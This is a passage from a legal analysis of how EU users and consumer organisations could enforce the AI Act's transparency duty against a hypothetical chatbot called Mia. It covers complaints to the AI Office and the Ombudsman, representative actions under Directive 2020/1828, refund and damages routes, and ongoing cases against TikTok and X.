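Under Article 265, which covers failure to act, the user would formally call on the Commission to act, wait two months, and then have two more months to sue. But an individual can bring this action only if the Commission failed to address an act to her, and the AI Act does not provide for any decision addressed to a complainant.

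If the Office does write back and refuses to investigate, she could try to have the refusal annulled under Article 263, but the letter would have to change her legal position. A rejection can do so in competition law, where the rules give complainants a formal status. They can comment before the Commission rejects their complaint, and they can challenge the rejection. The Commission may set priorities, but since the Automec judgment of 1992 (T-24/90) it has had to examine complaints carefully and give reasons. Where complainants lack such a status, the Court has been much less willing to allow challenges. In 2005 (C-141/02 P) it refused to let a mobile operator challenge the Commission's decision not to pursue Austria over licence fees.

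The AI Act looks more like the second case. Its wording is a little better for complainants than that of the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission has no obligation to follow up on information from third parties. A lawyer could argue that "taken into account" implies careful examination, but a lawsuit based on that argument would be risky.

If the Office opens an investigation and then drops it, Article 75c(9) requires a formal decision to close the case. That decision is easier to challenge than silence because it clearly exists and has legal effect. The user would still have to show that it concerns her directly and individually, meaning that it affects her differently from everybody else. As one of thousands of Mia's users, she will almost certainly fail. A competitor might succeed if the decision seriously harmed its market position.

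If the case ends in binding commitments instead and the company breaks them, Article 75b lets the Office reopen the case "upon request". The article does not specify whose request, so a user who sees that the promised notice has disappeared can at least ask the Office to reopen the case.

Outside the courts, the complainant has rights beyond those in Article 85. Article 41 of the Charter requires EU institutions to handle people's affairs fairly and within a reasonable time. It also entitles anyone who writes to them in an official EU language to an answer in that language. A complainant to the AI Office can therefore insist on a reply, though Article 41 does not guarantee a detailed one. Article 41 does not bind national authorities, but similar principles of good administration apply to them.

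If she gets no reply, she can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. Complaining is free and doesn't require a lawyer. The Ombudsman cannot overturn a decision or order an investigation of Mia, but can find that the Commission ignored someone or delayed without good reason. Only EU citizens, residents and organisations based in the EU have the right to complain to the Ombudsman, so an American user living in the US could write to the AI Office but could not complain to the Ombudsman if the office didn't reply.

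### The procedural rules still in draft

The European Commission's detailed rules for investigating general-purpose AI models give complainants a role. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), if a downstream provider's complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission must let that provider give its views before closing them.

The October 2026 draft on AI systems seems to contain nothing similar for complainants under Article 85. According to Rijo, it covers companies' access to the file, the protection of business secrets and the time limits for fines. The Commission planned to adopt it by the end of 2026. The Future of Life Institute still called it a draft on 19 November, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted it since.

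The rules for systems may be narrower because the Commission's powers over them are narrower. The Act lets the Commission regulate the conduct of proceedings and their procedural safeguards in general for models, while Articles 75c and 75d mention only access to the file, disclosure and limitation periods for systems. The Commission could still promise complainants a hearing as a matter of practice, but a right to one would probably require another amendment to the Act.

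## Representative actions for consumers under Directive 2020/1828

Few people would go to court over a €10-a-month chatbot subscription, but a consumer organisation can sue on behalf of all Mia's users at once, without waiting for an authority to act on a complaint. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) requires every member state to allow these lawsuits, known as representative actions, against companies that break the EU laws listed in its Annex I. The list already included the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, and Article 110 of the AI Act adds the AI Act.

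Article 110 began to apply on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 85 did, because the July amendments brought its start date forward. Annex I to the Directive lists the whole Act, so a representative action can in principle concern any of its duties once that duty applies. That might include the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55, which the public cannot complain about under Article 85. A model provider would object that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce those duties, and the point seems unsettled.

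An organisation sues under the national law that implements the directive. The German and Dutch laws cover consumer claims in general, so Article 110 changes little there. A country whose law has its own list of EU acts may first have to add the AI Act to that list.

### Who can sue, and whom

Only a qualified entity, an organisation or public body that a member state has approved for the purpose, can bring a representative action. Each country sets its own criteria for domestic actions. An organisation that wants to sue in other member states must meet the directive's criteria. It must be a non-profit with at least 12 months of public work for consumers, and businesses with an interest in the lawsuit must not influence it. The Commission publishes a list of these organisations, and courts across the EU must accept the list as proof that a listed organisation may sue. An action is "cross-border"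 when the organisation sues outside the country that approved it, wherever the consumers live.

The defendant must be a "trader", meaning a person or company acting for business purposes. The infringement must harm, or be capable of harming, the collective interests of consumers, who are people acting outside their trade or profession. Mia's provider is clearly a trader, and its subscribers are clearly consumers.

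A lawsuit also avoids two of the problems with complaints. The organisation does not need to know whose language model Mia runs on, because it sues the provider in any case. It does not need a market surveillance authority either, so a Danish qualified entity could go to court even while Denmark has no authority to receive complaints.

### Stopping the practice

Under Article 8 of the directive, the organisation can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement. National law may require it to contact the company first and wait two weeks. If the matter is urgent, the court can issue a provisional order before it decides the case.

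The organisation does not have to prove that any user lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and users do not have to sign up. For Mia, records of a few test conversations might be enough to show a breach of Article 50(1).

Suppose Mia has 100,000 subscribers at €10 a month. An injunction would get current and future subscribers a notice, but no money. The provider would keep the €4 million it collected from August to November, and would lose future income only if people cancelled after reading the notice.

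A German case about a real chatbot had a similar result. In Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, won an injunction against Snap over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Snap may no longer use data from the chatbot for advertising in the way it had described to users, or preselect alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Each breach can cost up to €250,000, which for Mia would be a quarter of a month's revenue. Apart from legal costs, the court ordered Snap to pay only €242.99 plus interest, to the federation. The interest runs from June 2024 and the hearing took place in July 2026, so the case probably took about two years.

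The federation based that case on data protection and did not need the AI Act. But courts also issue injunctions under newer EU regulations. In March 2026, OLG Bamberg (2026), a higher regional court in Bavaria, ordered a large platform to change its recommendation settings and its form for reporting illegal content, both under the Digital Services Act. heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg* identifies the platform as TikTok. The court held that the rule on reporting content protects consumers directly, not just incidentally. That should be at least as easy to argue for Article 50(1) of the AI Act.

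### Getting money back

Article 9 of the directive covers redress, which includes compensation, repair, a lower price, ending the contract and a refund. A court can order these only "as available under Union or national law". The directive therefore gives consumers a way to claim money together, but another law has to entitle them to it. The AI Act is not such a law, because it contains no right to damages.

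| | Injunction | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| Do users have to join? | No | Depends on the country |
| Must the organisation prove a loss? | No | Usually, under the law that provides the remedy |
| Must it prove intent or negligence? | No | Depends on that law |
| Best result for Mia's 100,000 subscribers | A notice in the app | A notice does not follow, but up to €4 million in refunds for August to November |

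Consumer law is the most promising basis for a refund, and Article 2(9) of the AI Act (text from Osborne Clarke) does not affect it. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices entitles consumers to compensation when a company misleads them. Bavaria's highest regional court (BayObLG) confirmed in *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026) that organisations can in principle claim this compensation in a representative action. The consumer organisation lost that case, which concerned new advertising and lower quality on a streaming service.

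In Germany, this claim requires at least negligence, and the deception must have caused the consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. Mia's provider would argue that many subscribers guessed the truth and stayed because they liked the app. If only 30,000 subscribers would have declined to sign up had they known the truth, the claim falls from €4 million to €1.2 million, and someone has to identify those subscribers.

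Contract law might avoid this problem. Under EU rules on digital services, an app must meet the standard that consumers can reasonably expect, taking existing law into account. If the app falls short and the company fails to fix it, consumers can get a proportionate price reduction without proving that anyone deceived them. If a court decided that Mia was worth €2 a month less without a notice, the subscribers would get €800,000 in total for the four months. But the court would first have to accept that a missing notice makes the service defective, and then decide how much less the service was worth.

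The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data, so a user who became clinically depressed because of Mia could use it. It does not cover a wasted subscription fee, such as a subscriber's €40.

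The injured user would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably count, but it is less clear that a duty to inform people does. The new product liability directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules apply to Mia unless the provider substantially modifies it after that date. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the old rules cover software.

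### Similar claims, opt-in and funding

Even when claims have a good legal basis, a court must be able to decide thousands of them together, and in Germany they must be essentially alike. On 18 November 2026, Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2026) ruled that subscribers to a streaming service were in principle entitled to refunds, with interest, for price increases in 2021 and 2022. The ruling covers people living in Germany who registered for the action, had not agreed to the increase and paid the higher price at least once. Billing records should be enough to establish much of that. For Mia's subscribers, such records would show what each person paid but not what that person believed.

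Compensation for distress is harder still to claim collectively. According to Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed an action against X in April because users' non-material harm under the GDPR depended on too many individual facts. These included how long and how intensively each person had used the platform, how sensitive the data was and how much fear or distress they felt. The court refused to assume an "average" user or award everyone a minimum sum. If other courts follow this reasoning, an organisation could hardly claim a flat €500 for every user who had confided in Mia. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view in October 2025 and allowed such GDPR claims to proceed together.

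The directive lets each country decide whether consumers have to join a redress action (opt-in) or are included unless they leave (opt-out). Germany uses opt-in, and people can register until three weeks after the hearing ends. Dutch actions usually include everyone affected in the Netherlands who does not opt out. This choice can affect whether a case is worth bringing. If 5,000 of Mia's 100,000 subscribers register, a complete victory yields €200,000 instead of €4 million. Consumers who live outside the court's country must always opt in.

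Countries also differ on whether investors may pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. Irish law generally forbids it. German law caps the investor's share at 10%, or €20,000 in the example with 5,000 registrations, which would probably not cover the lawyers' fees. Under the directive, a competitor of the defendant may not fund the action, and investors may not control it.

Dutch courts check claimants' funding closely. The Dutch foundation SOMI (2026) reports that, in another case against X, the Amsterdam District Court made it prove that it had enough money and that its funders did not control the claim. The court admitted the case in October 2026, more than two years after SOMI filed it. The case concerns data protection and the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

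### Using a complaint and a lawsuit together

A complaint under Article 85 does not have to come from a qualified entity, so a small digital-rights group could report Mia to the authority and a large consumer organisation could later sue.

The order could serve as evidence in a redress action. Under Article 15 of the directive, the organisation can use a national authority or court's final finding that a company harmed consumers' collective interests by breaking the law, if the action is against the same company for the same practice. The finding does not bind the court hearing the action, but it would spare the organisation much of the work of proving that Mia lacked a notice. A finding becomes final only once no ordinary appeal is possible, which can take years.

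Article 15 mentions only authorities and courts "of any Member State", so it does not literally cover decisions by the AI Office. An organisation could still submit the Office's published decision, and a national court would be unlikely to ignore it. Binding commitments would be much less useful, because they would get users the notice but leave the organisation with no finding to rely on.

The organisation can also seek an injunction first. That case either pauses the time limit for users' refund claims or restarts it once the case ends. The court can order the company to disclose important evidence it holds. For instance, the organisation might ask for internal tests of how many people mistook Mia for a human, which a complainant under Article 85 has no right to see.

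The consumer federation vzbv, which won the Snapchat case, evidently does not see lawsuits as a substitute for public supervision. Its statement to the Bundestag on Germany's implementing law, *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026), called on lawmakers to take consumers into account in AI supervision.

### The AI Act in court so far

In February 2025, SOMI filed four actions in Germany against TikTok and X. Its lawyers argue in Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025) that TikTok's addictive design breaks the AI Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative systems. They announced the actions on 5 February, three days after the ban began to apply. SOMI wants €500 to €2,000 for each of about 20 million German TikTok users, which would total €10 billion to €40 billion if they all registered, though that is very unlikely.

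The argument faces two difficulties. The ban applies only if there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so showing that an app is hard to stop using is not enough. Because the AI Act provides no damages, SOMI must either persuade a court to accept the ban as a basis for compensation under German tort law or rely on the GDPR instead. No judgment in the TikTok cases is on public record.

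The X litigation has gone further, but the claims in the Berlin judgment, as Gibson Dunn describes them, rest on the GDPR, so the ruling does not appear to decide anything about the AI Act. MLex's *Dismissal of Berlin GDPR lawsuit against X to be appealed* (2026) reports that SOMI announced its appeal the day after the ruling and said it felt "confident". Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 25 February 2027 (Schebitz, *BGH prüft Abhilfeklage gegen X wegen Datenschutzverstößen*, 2026). The court's decision on how similar claims must be will also affect any future German redress action under the AI Act.

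### People who are not consumers

Many of the people whom the AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect cannot use these actions. Job applicants are not consumers in their dealings with an employer, and neither are workers whose shifts an algorithm assigns. Migrants whose asylum claims an AI system helps to assess and people whom the police misidentify with facial recognition are dealing with public authorities, not traders. A publicly owned company can be a trader, for example when it sells electricity, but a welfare office deciding on benefits is not.

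Credit scoring is the main exception. Someone who applies for a personal loan is a consumer and the bank is a trader, so once the high-risk rules apply, a consumer organisation could sue over a scoring system that violates those rules. The same applies to AI that sets prices for life and health insurance.

National law can go further than the directive. Dutch collective actions are open to groups other than consumers, so a trade union there could in principle sue over recruitment software. In a country that has only the directive's minimum, a rejected job applicant has only a complaint under Article 85 and any lawsuit he can bring on his own.
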